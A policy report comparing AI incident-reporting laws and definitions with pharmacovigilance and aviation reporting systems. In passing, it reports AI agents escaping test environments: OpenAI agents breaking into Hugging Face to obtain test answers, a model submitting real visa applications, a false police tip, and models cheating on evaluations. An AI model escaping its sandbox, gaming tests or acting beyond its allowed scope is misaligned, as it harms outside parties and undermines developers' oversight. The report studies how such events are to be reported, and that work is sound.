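New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

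This definition excludes some events that most people would expect a government to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have five days to report the theft.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. New York's requirement starts on 1 January 2027, and reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier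 AI Models*, 2026).

Whether a 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one depends on when each period begins. In the text that New York's governor agreed with lawmakers, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigated for a month before reaching that conclusion could arguably still meet the deadline by reporting on day 33.

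The state reports will also contain less than the European ones. Arnold and Llerena describe the state requirements as little more than the date and a brief summary. Under the EU's Code, a company reports the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the evidence of the model's involvement, and its own response. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Even if a company reported the same event to both California and the EU, an analyst might not be able to tell that the two reports matched.

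Few analysts will see the Californian reports, because they are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary, starting in 2027.

### Washington asks for reports without a law

Fischer and Presta found that no federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running software or filling in web forms. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the federal government nevertheless began demanding reports in October 2026. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil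 Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

The day after that, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and so compromises the operator's safeguards for keeping it to its task or under human supervision. Such an event qualifies even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the event is not a control incident.

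The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the causes and strengthen their controls before they resume work.

The federal process could eventually replace the state ones. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. For now, the federal practices are voluntary and cover events that the state laws leave out, so they don't seem ready to replace the state processes.

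The table compares all of these rules.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Must harm have happened? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | No duty to report | None | Yes | Published in 2024 |
| OECD: AI hazard | No duty to report | None | No | Published in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority of the country where it happened or, for some systems, the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
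| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; in the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, but the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life | In three of four categories | 1 January 2026 |
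| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | In three of four categories | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to a state agency | 72 hours | In three of four categories | Start of 2027 |
| US federal practices | Developers of advanced agents, voluntarily, to NIST, the NSA and CISA | None in law; the White House task force wants immediate disclosure | No | October 2026 |

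### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intruders were its own agents, based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, by all accounts without being told to.

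This is an AI incident in the OECD's sense if a break-in counts as harm to property, which seems a fair reading. The definition has no minimum amount of damage and includes harm that arises during development. If the break-in did no such harm, it would still clearly be an AI hazard.

Nobody was injured, which rules out three of California's four categories. Arnold and Llerena examined the remaining one, deception of the developer. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, although the agents might equally have been using every available means to complete the task. They also thought the break-in arguably happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill, not to see whether its agents would attack a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was a materially increased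 catastrophic risk, since an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. California's officials reached the same practical result and said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The analysis would have been the same under New York's and Illinois's laws, had they been in force.

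In the EU, Article 73 did not apply because OpenAI had not put the agents on the market as a high-risk system. It is less clear whether Article 55 did. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the breach but that companies might not have to report future ones. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since the breach arguably caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). It is also disputed whether the Act covers testing at all. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption exempts tests.

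OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The AI Office found the information insufficient and sent formal requests for more to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, publicly used the milder term "Requests for Information" and didn't name the companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the European Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

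If California and the EU had pooled their mandatory and voluntary reports at the end of July, the breach would have counted once for the EU and not at all for California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The difference would have come entirely from the reporting rules and from OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office.

### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it used the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

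Almost none of the definitions in the table fit this case. It caused no obvious harm, so it was not an AI incident for the OECD or a serious incident for the EU. It could count as an AI hazard, since a complete application in a real person's name might have caused that person trouble. The EU's Code would require a report only if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, which is hard to argue because the website accepted the forms as it would from anyone. The state laws would require a report only if there was evidence that the model had deceived Anthropic and that the risk of a catastrophe had grown, and Hoefer's account suggests neither.

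The federal practices fit the episode much better. Hoefer thinks it looks like a control incident, because the model left its practice environment without instructions and entered a real government process. The Hugging Face breach would also qualify, although it happened three months before the agencies published their definition.

None of the laws in the table sets a time limit for noticing an incident, so a report can meet its deadline and still come long after the event. Another of Anthropic's disclosures gives an example. In July, a model under test sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They complained about a delay of roughly two months, but almost all of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. The company could therefore have met a 15-day deadline that started when it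 became aware of the incident.

### Should companies wait for harm?

A harm-based trigger gives companies a relatively clear duty. A company can usually find out whether someone died. It's much harder to establish what might have happened if an agent had run for another hour, and two honest companies could give very different answers. Harm is also easier for outsiders to notice, which makes it riskier for a company to stay silent.

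A harm-based trigger also keeps the number of reports manageable. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a large developer runs a million automated tests a week, and in one of every thousand the model tries to get round a restriction. If each attempt were reportable, that one company would file 52,000 reports a year, more than all the records in ADREP. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would each have to read more than 1,400 a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people have to check.

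These reasons justify some limit, but not the present ones. The European duty is not very clear in practice, because a company has to decide what "serious" means and whether its system "indirectly" caused the harm. The American threshold is so high that, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, had clearly met it by the end of November 2026. Governments learn nothing from a rule that produces no reports, however manageable it is.

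Arnold and Llerena also object that if companies have to report only disasters, the government will mostly receive information it could have got from the press. They add that the deception category requires companies to know things that only an investigation could establish, such as whether an agent meant to deceive and whether the event signals a greater risk of catastrophe. A report is supposed to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the results first.

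The strongest argument for including near misses is that they are much more common than disasters. Suppose that one in every 200 escapes from a test environment seriously hurts someone. A system that covers only serious harm would receive its first report after 200 escapes on average, while a system that included near misses would receive one after the first escape. Aviation regulators accepted this reasoning when they added serious incidents to Annex 13. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Under the EU's Code, companies are asked for data on near misses only as background, when the near misses seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

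Without a duty to report, companies also decide when to disclose a failure. Fischer and Presta write that Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, only when a newspaper asked for comment.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and a trial of safe harbours to encourage candour. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, they would let companies send a short notice first and the details later, and report less urgent events periodically.

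A short list of named events seems the best starting point. "An agent acted outside its test environment" is about as easy to verify as an injury. Unlike the current state definition, it would have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. It would also exclude the thousands of failed attempts that never left the test environment. The federal definition of a control incident is close to this, although companies will disagree about which uninstructed actions are "significant".

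Reports of near misses are harder to compare than reports of harm. An injured person may complain, but often only the developer can see that an agent briefly left its test environment. A company that reviews all its logs will find more such events than one that reviews a tenth of them, and so will look less safe. Switzerland may have looked less safe than Austria for the same reason.

Periodic reports would also make incidents harder to count consistently. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine several events into one anonymous summary, which would save work for both the companies and the recipients. But if one developer reports 40 escapes in a quarter as 40 events and another reports 40 escapes as a single recurring fault, their totals can't be compared until both use the same rule for what counts as one event.

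## One incident or many

Two countries can require reports of the same events and still end up with different totals, because people disagree about where one incident stops and the next begins. An airliner crash that injures 200 people is one accident in ADREP, but a contaminated medicine that injures as many can produce 200 reports in VigiBase, because each report covers one patient.

Public collections of AI failures use still other units. Editors of the AI Incident Database, who work from news stories and public submissions, give each event one number and attach all the news reports about it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor counts a cluster of news articles about the same event as one incident.

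| System | Unit of count | A failure that injures 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | One patient | Up to 200 reports |
| Safety Gate | One measure against a product | One alert once an authority acts, plus any follow-up actions elsewhere |
| ADREP | One occurrence | One accident |
| AI Incident Database | One event, with many news reports | One incident |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | One cluster of news articles | One incident, if all the articles land in the same cluster |

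### How one case becomes several reports

Even when everyone agrees on the unit, the same case can reach the pool more than once. Suppose a woman in Strasbourg develops liver failure while taking a new heart medicine. Her doctor reports it to the French national centre and also tells the manufacturer, which files its own report. She then goes to a hospital across the border in Germany, where another doctor reports the case to the German authorities. All three reports can end up in VigiBase, where they look like three patients unless someone links them.

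*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) defines duplicates as unlinked reports of the same adverse event in the same patient at the same time. Cases published in medical journals are especially likely to be duplicated, because many organisations screen the journals and each may report the same article.

Duplicates matter for comparisons because they are much more common in some countries' reports than in others. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010. Duplicates made up 2.5% of reports overall, but 15% of Austria's and 0.7% of Spain's. At those rates, if doctors in each country had reported 1,000 real cases, the pooled data would have contained about 1,180 reports from Austria and 1,010 from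 Spain. These rates are old, and only about half of the reports contained enough information to check for duplicates.

When a reaction is rare, a few duplicates can distort the count of cases. In one American analysis that Kiguba and colleagues cite, 28 of 141 reports linking quinine to a shortage of blood platelets were duplicates. Without a check for duplicates, five reports about one patient would meet the five-report minimum that Panajotovikj and Mestres set for a signal.

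Estimates of duplication also depend on how people look for it. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, used VigiBase data from December 2022 and excluded 2% of reports as suspected duplicates. Three years later, Panajotovikj and Mestres removed 7%. The database had grown by then, but much of the difference probably comes from the methods.

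Kiguba and colleagues recommend the simplest remedy, a worldwide case number that stays the same whenever someone forwards the report. But Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs of VigiBase reports through such numbers. For the rest, software has to compare the reports' contents.

### Scoring a possible match

The usual method is probabilistic record linkage. For each field in a pair of reports, it compares the probability of the observed agreement if the reports describe the same case with the probability if they describe unrelated cases.

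Suppose one report in 4,096 lists a certain heart medicine. The chance that two unrelated reports both list it is 1/4,096 × 1/4,096. If the reports describe the same case and nobody has made a mistake, the chance is 1/4,096. Agreement on this medicine is therefore 4,096 times as likely for duplicates as for unrelated reports. For paracetamol, which might appear in one report in 32, agreement is only 32 times as likely.

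Analysts convert these ratios into logarithms so they can add them. In base 2, the heart medicine scores 12 points, because 2¹² is 4,096, and paracetamol scores 5. Each point doubles the odds that the two reports describe the same case. A blank field scores zero, and a disagreement subtracts points, though fewer for reactions than for medicines, because people often code the same reaction differently.

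The table scores two invented pairs of reports.

| Field | Pair A | Points | Pair B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Both name the heart medicine (1 in 4,096) | +12 | Both name paracetamol (1 in 32) | +5 |
| Main reaction | Both name liver failure (1 in 512) | +9 | Both name nausea (1 in 16) | +4 |
| Age | Both 71 (1 in 64) | +6 | Both 71 (1 in 64) | +6 |
| Sex | Both female (1 in 2) | +1 | Both female (1 in 2) | +1 |
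| Second reaction | Only one mentions dizziness | −2 | Neither mentions one | 0 |
| Total | | 26 | | 16 |

Suppose about one in a million pairs in this database is a duplicate. A score of 20 points brings the odds to about even, since 2²⁰ is about a million, so the analysts set the cut-off at 20. Pair A passes, with odds of about 64 to 1 that it is a duplicate. Pair B fails, with odds of about 16 to 1 against. Its two reports agree on everything they mention, but those details are common, since many 71-year-old women take paracetamol and many people feel sick.

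Adding up points like this assumes that the fields are independent, but often they are not. A medicine and its known side effects tend to appear together, so the software for VigiBase corrects for such combinations.

### A new model for VigiBase

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a matching system called vigiMatch for more than ten years. The older version took the frequency of each medicine and reaction from worldwide reports. Barrett and colleagues, who work at the centre, explain that this caused many false matches in countries whose reports differ from the global pattern. For instance, a malaria medicine may be rare worldwide but common in one African country, so two unrelated reports from that country would score too highly as a match because both name it. Mass treatment campaigns make this worse because many similar people take the same medicine at about the same time.

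The new version uses frequencies from the country the reports come from. It also extracts dates from the written description of each case and has separate models for medicines and vaccines. Each model learned from labelled pairs how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

The team tested it on a copy of VigiBase from January 2023, leaving out COVID-19 vaccines. To measure false alarms, they fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor on the team judged every flagged pair. For medicines, 54 of the new model's 100 pairs were real duplicates, compared with 41 for the old version. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. For vaccines, 92 of the new model's 100 pairs were real duplicates, but the team had no old result to compare because the centre had stopped using the old version on vaccines.

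The evidence that the new model misses fewer duplicates is stronger. The team ran both versions on known duplicates, including sets from American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities. For medicines, the new version found between 40% and 86% of them, depending on the set, and the old one between 24% and 53%. The new version did better on every set. Even a person could not identify every duplicate in VigiBase, because national centres often hold details that they do not share with it.

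Barrett and colleagues also ran both versions on all the reports from three unnamed countries, two in Africa and one in Europe. For each country, the doctor checked 15 of the pairs that each version flagged.

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in VigiBase | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Reports the old version would remove | 5,679 (30%) | 860 (20%) | 28 (3%) |
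| Reports the new version would remove | 286 (2%) | 120 (3%) | 17 (2%) |
| Real duplicates among 15 pairs, old version | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Real duplicates among 15 pairs, new version | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The old version would have made countries harder to compare instead of easier. It would have removed almost a third of country A's reports as duplicates, though most of them probably weren't, and hardly any of the European country's. The new version seems to have fixed most of this problem, but fifteen pairs per country are too few to tell whether it now works equally well everywhere.

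### One faulty model in fifty countries

With AI, near-identical reports may all be genuine, because the same fault can harm different people in many countries within days. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. None of the laws they examined defines the general term "incident".

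Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version sometimes misplaces a decimal point when it converts doses of children's medicine. Other companies have built the model into 80 health apps, and each app leads to at least one overdose. By the time the developer fixes the fault, 600 children in 50 countries have received an overdose.

| Count by | Incidents | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
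| Model fault | 1 | Finding and fixing the cause | The total is the same whether the fault harms one child or 600 |
| Jurisdiction | 50 | Knowing which authorities need to act | The EU can add 27 to the total and the United States only one |
| Deployment | 80 | Correcting or withdrawing particular apps | An app with a hundred users counts as much as one with a million |
| Person harmed | 600 | Measuring harm and calculating rates | Someone has to find the children and connect the overdoses to the apps |

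If each app's maker instead filed one report in every country where its app had harmed a child, the total could range from 80 to 600.

Whether to count overdoses or faults depends on the question. If the apps had performed three million dose conversions, one in 5,000 would have led to an overdose, a rate parents and regulators could use. Dividing one fault by three million conversions would not give them a useful rate.

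A shared pool could count incidents in more than one way. Each fault could have one reference number, linked to every report of it, while each report still stated the app, the country and how many people were harmed. Safety Gate already works a little like this, with one alert for a product and separate follow-up actions in other countries.

The hard part is linking reports that share a cause. A regulator in Kenya may know which app gave the wrong dose but not which model the app runs on. The developer is usually best placed to see the connection, but it also has a reason to prefer counting 600 overdoses as one incident.

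### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Whether to count incidents separately or together can also determine whether other countries hear about them. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a way to decide which AI incidents need an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight questions. An assessor goes through them in order:

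1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is unclear, keep it for now.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has an emergency occurred? This means expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or a developer that cannot be sure of shutting its system down. Escalate at once, much as countries must always notify the WHO of certain diseases.
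4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a cluster. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for different models that behave in the same harmful way.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does harm that crosses borders require international coordination? If so, escalate.
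7. Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same thing happen to other developers' systems or in other countries? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers help. The team tried the criteria on ten cases.

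| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on targets in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Many small harms across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
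| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | A pattern across companies and borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe on a larger scale |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military system |
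| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not judged a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated fake news | Escalate | A cluster of linked incidents |
| A linked Russian network published disinformation for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Severe harm across borders |

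A single awkward case in a walkthrough like this can reveal a gap in a rule, but the walkthrough cannot show how often the framework would make mistakes. The team wrote the criteria, chose the cases to cover different risks and judged the outcomes, with no independent right answers to compare them with, so the finding that half the cases led to escalation cannot be generalized to other AI incidents. All ten cases were also public, so the test left out incidents known only inside a company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and suggest exercises with a wider group.

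Their results are not entirely consistent. They discarded the Israeli case under a military exclusion, although their second criterion has no such exclusion. They rated its severity at level 5, which would otherwise have led to escalation. They also rated the harm to chatbot users at level 3 in one passage and level 4 in another.

Even the number of cases depends on what counts as one incident. The Russian influence campaign is one case in this report but four entries in the AI Incident Database, and one of those entries is also this report's tenth case.

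From the test and their reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that can cause authorities to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may know that someone has stolen its model, but it can't see what the thief does with it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Many small harms with the same cause may never reach the threshold.
- **Using legal terms that are hard to test.** A company in a hurry can't easily decide whether an incident breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
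- **Expecting a distinct event.** Some harms are standing conditions, which continue at a low level across many people with no single event to report.

The first pattern is easy to confirm from California's law, but the team did not measure how many incidents authorities miss for any of these reasons.

### Adding up related incidents

EU financial regulation already has a rule for adding up small incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), lesser failures count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the conditions for a major incident. The regulation requires both the time window and the shared cause, although Gomez and colleagues describe them as alternatives.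 Firms report these failures in aggregated form, according to the consultancy Springflod's copy of the reporting rules, *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025).

Suppose a faulty update takes down a bank's payment service three times in a month. Each failure affects a different 4% of customers and costs €40,000. DORA's thresholds include more than 10% of customers and more than €100,000 in costs. No single failure reaches either threshold, but together they exceed both, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

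The rule works well for a bank because the bank can see all of its own failures. In the invented dosing case, each app's maker might know of only seven or eight overdoses and not know that 79 other apps had the same problem. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a single developer can reliably match only incidents with a shared technical cause. To find similar behaviour across different companies' models, a central body would need data from all of them.

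Time windows can also split a series of related incidents. If the next incident in the Russian campaign had come after the window closed, the framework would have treated it as new, with no way to reopen the earlier cluster when evidence of a connection emerged. Each aggregated report should also state how many failures it covers, or the totals won't be comparable.

### Harm with no single event

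Aggregation doesn't solve the problem of standing conditions. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these users would have been ill anyway, and it is often impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused the signs in any one person.

Counting every such user as a new incident each week would produce about 26 million incidents a year, more than half the total number of reports in VigiBase. If the whole condition counted as one incident, regulators would hear about it once and might not find out if it got worse. It could also qualify permanently for escalation under the framework's cross-border criterion, which would make escalation meaningless.

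Gomez and colleagues propose reporting changes in the rate instead. Banks treat fraud, which never stops, in a similar way, escalating only when losses exceed an agreed limit. AI developers would first need common definitions of each harm, then continuous measurements, and finally limits for sudden jumps or sustained rises.

With 700 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07% means 490,000 people in a normal week. If a new version of the model raised the rate to 0.09%, another 140,000 people a week would show risk factors, and the developer would report the increase. Someone would then have to investigate, because the cause might instead be a change in who uses the chatbot or in the software that looks for signs of illness.

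Companies' published figures don't yet allow such comparisons. OpenAI's figure is a share of users. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could distort people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe forms in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The two figures measure different harms in different units. If 1,000 people have 20 conversations each and only one conversation in total is harmful, the rate is one in 1,000 users but one in 20,000 conversations.

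A limit on changes also doesn't test whether the starting rate is acceptable. A company with a steady rate of 0.2% would report nothing, while a company whose rate rose from 0.02% to 0.04% might have to report, even though its users are only a fifth as likely to show signs of harm. Regulators would therefore need to see the rates themselves and set a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on increases.

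## Shared vocabularies for what happened

Once two countries agree on what counts as one incident, they still have to describe it in the same words. In medicine and aviation, people called coders translate every report into the pool's taxonomy. This lets users search reports from many countries together, but it does much less to make the counts comparable, because coders can choose different terms for the same event.

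### From "queasy" to an organ class

Medicine regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which was developed under the ICH and has more than 80,000 terms on five levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* illustrates the levels with the word "queasy".

| Level | Term for this patient |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Queasy |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
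| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term. Each of these belongs to a single preferred term, which stands for one medical concept, so the higher levels follow automatically. Analysts usually count cases by preferred term, according to LIMSWiki, so a patient who felt queasy and one who reported nausea are counted together.

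Some lowest level terms are exact synonyms of their preferred term, as "joint inflammation" is of "arthritis", but others are only close in meaning. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) gives the example of "bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of both outer ears, which belongs to the preferred term "otitis externa". An analyst who counts preferred terms can't tell whether one ear was inflamed or both.

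A preferred term can belong to several organ classes. Influenza, for example, is both an infection and a disease of the airways. One class is always primary, so totals by organ class don't count the same case twice. MedDRA also has Standardised MedDRA Queries, ready-made lists of preferred terms that an analyst can search for together when the terms for a condition are scattered across the dictionary.

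### What E2B adds to the term

VigiBase used the WHO Adverse Reaction Terminology (WHO-ART) before MedDRA became widespread in the mid-2000s. MedDRA's developers included the WHO-ART terms in MedDRA, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre linked old terms to new ones so that old reports stayed searchable.

Linking the terms could not make ambiguous ones clearer. Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* that people used the WHO-ART term "interstitial pneumonia" sometimes for unusual infections and sometimes for lung disease without infection, such as scarring. If a conversion table assigns every report with that term to the same category, it will put some of them under the wrong disease.

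Besides the medical term for the reaction, an E2B report has separate fields, many with fixed options, for the type of reporter, the dose, the dates, the outcome and the reason the case counts as serious. Another field records whether each medicine was suspected of causing the reaction, suspected of interacting with another medicine, or just taken at the same time. Without this field, a search for nausea with a given antibiotic would mix patients whose doctors blamed the antibiotic with patients who happened to be taking it.

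Reports also have fields for the reaction in the reporter's own words and the MedDRA version the coder used, which help when terms turn out to be wrong or out of date.

### Aviation's categories can overlap

ADREP is the name of both ICAO's database and a taxonomy. The taxonomy consists of entities, such as an aircraft or an aerodrome, their attributes, and the permitted values of each attribute. In ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard*, for example, attribute 430 is the category of an occurrence, and value 24 means a problem with the aerodrome. Because the database stores numbers, it doesn't matter what language the coder works in.

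Every occurrence has a class (accident, serious incident or incident) and at least one category. The categories come from a team that ICAO set up in 1999 with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American group of officials and industry leaders. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines 36 categories, with notes on borderline cases. For example, a passenger's injury in the cabin normally belongs under "cabin safety events", but it goes under "turbulence encounter" if turbulence caused it and under "security related" if another passenger caused it.

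Suppose a bird flies into an engine, the engine fails, the crew lose control, and the aircraft crashes and burns. This accident belongs in four categories: bird, engine failure, loss of control in flight, and fire after impact. ICAO's *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026), a set of training slides, recommends entering the categories in the order the events occurred.

Recording a crash under several categories helps accident prevention, because analysts studying bird strikes and analysts studying engine failures can both find a crash that involved both. But it makes totals harder to compare. If a country has ten accidents that each fit four categories and its coders enter every category, it will have 40 entries. A country with the same accidents whose coders enter only the first category will have ten entries and, if engine failure wasn't listed first, apparently no engine failures.

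Coders also list the events that made up the accident in order, along with the factors that explain them. This can require careful investigation. *ECCAIRS Coding Guide* (Krastins, 2010) gives the example of an aircraft found beside the runway with a broken landing gear. The gear may have broken first and sent the aircraft off the runway, or leaving the runway may have broken the gear.

ECCAIRS, the software that applies this taxonomy, comes from the EU. ICAO has used it for ADREP since the early 2000s, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, now runs it. According to EASA's *The role of Taxonomies*, EASA also gradually took over the detailed upkeep of the taxonomy, although ICAO still lists its own accident investigation section as the maintainer.

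### The same lungs under different names

Interstitial lung disease is a group of more than 150 disorders that inflame or scar lung tissue. Nearly 400 medicines may cause it, and no single scan or test can confirm that a medicine did. MedDRA has a preferred term for "interstitial lung disease" and separate ones for "pneumonitis", "pulmonary fibrosis" and other members of the group. The broad standardised query for the disease covers 83 preferred terms.

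Freppel and colleagues used that query to see which terms people choose. In March 2024 they found 144,366 matching reports in VigiBase, and then studied the five medicines most often involved. These were amiodarone, a heart medicine; methotrexate, used for arthritis and cancer; everolimus, used for cancer and transplants; and two cancer immunotherapies, nivolumab and pembrolizumab. The table shows the main terms as a share of all the lung terms coded for each medicine.

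| Preferred term | Amiodarone | Methotrexate | Everolimus | Nivolumab | Pembrolizumab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial lung disease | 31% | 36% | 40% | 36% | 34% |
| Pneumonitis | 8% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 27% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Pulmonary toxicity | 12% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Immune-mediated lung disease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Some of this variety may well reflect medical differences, such as amiodarone scarring lungs more often than everolimus does. But reports on the same medicine also used different terms in different countries. In France and Japan, "interstitial lung disease" accounted for 55% to 96% of cases, depending on the medicine, while American and German reports more often used "pneumonitis".

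Suppose 100 patients in Japan and 100 in the United States suffer the same lung damage from the same medicine. Japanese coders record 80 of their cases as "interstitial lung disease", and American coders record 30 of theirs that way. An analyst who searches for only that term will conclude that the medicine is almost three times as harmful in Japan. Searching for all 83 terms for such damage would find 100 cases in each country.

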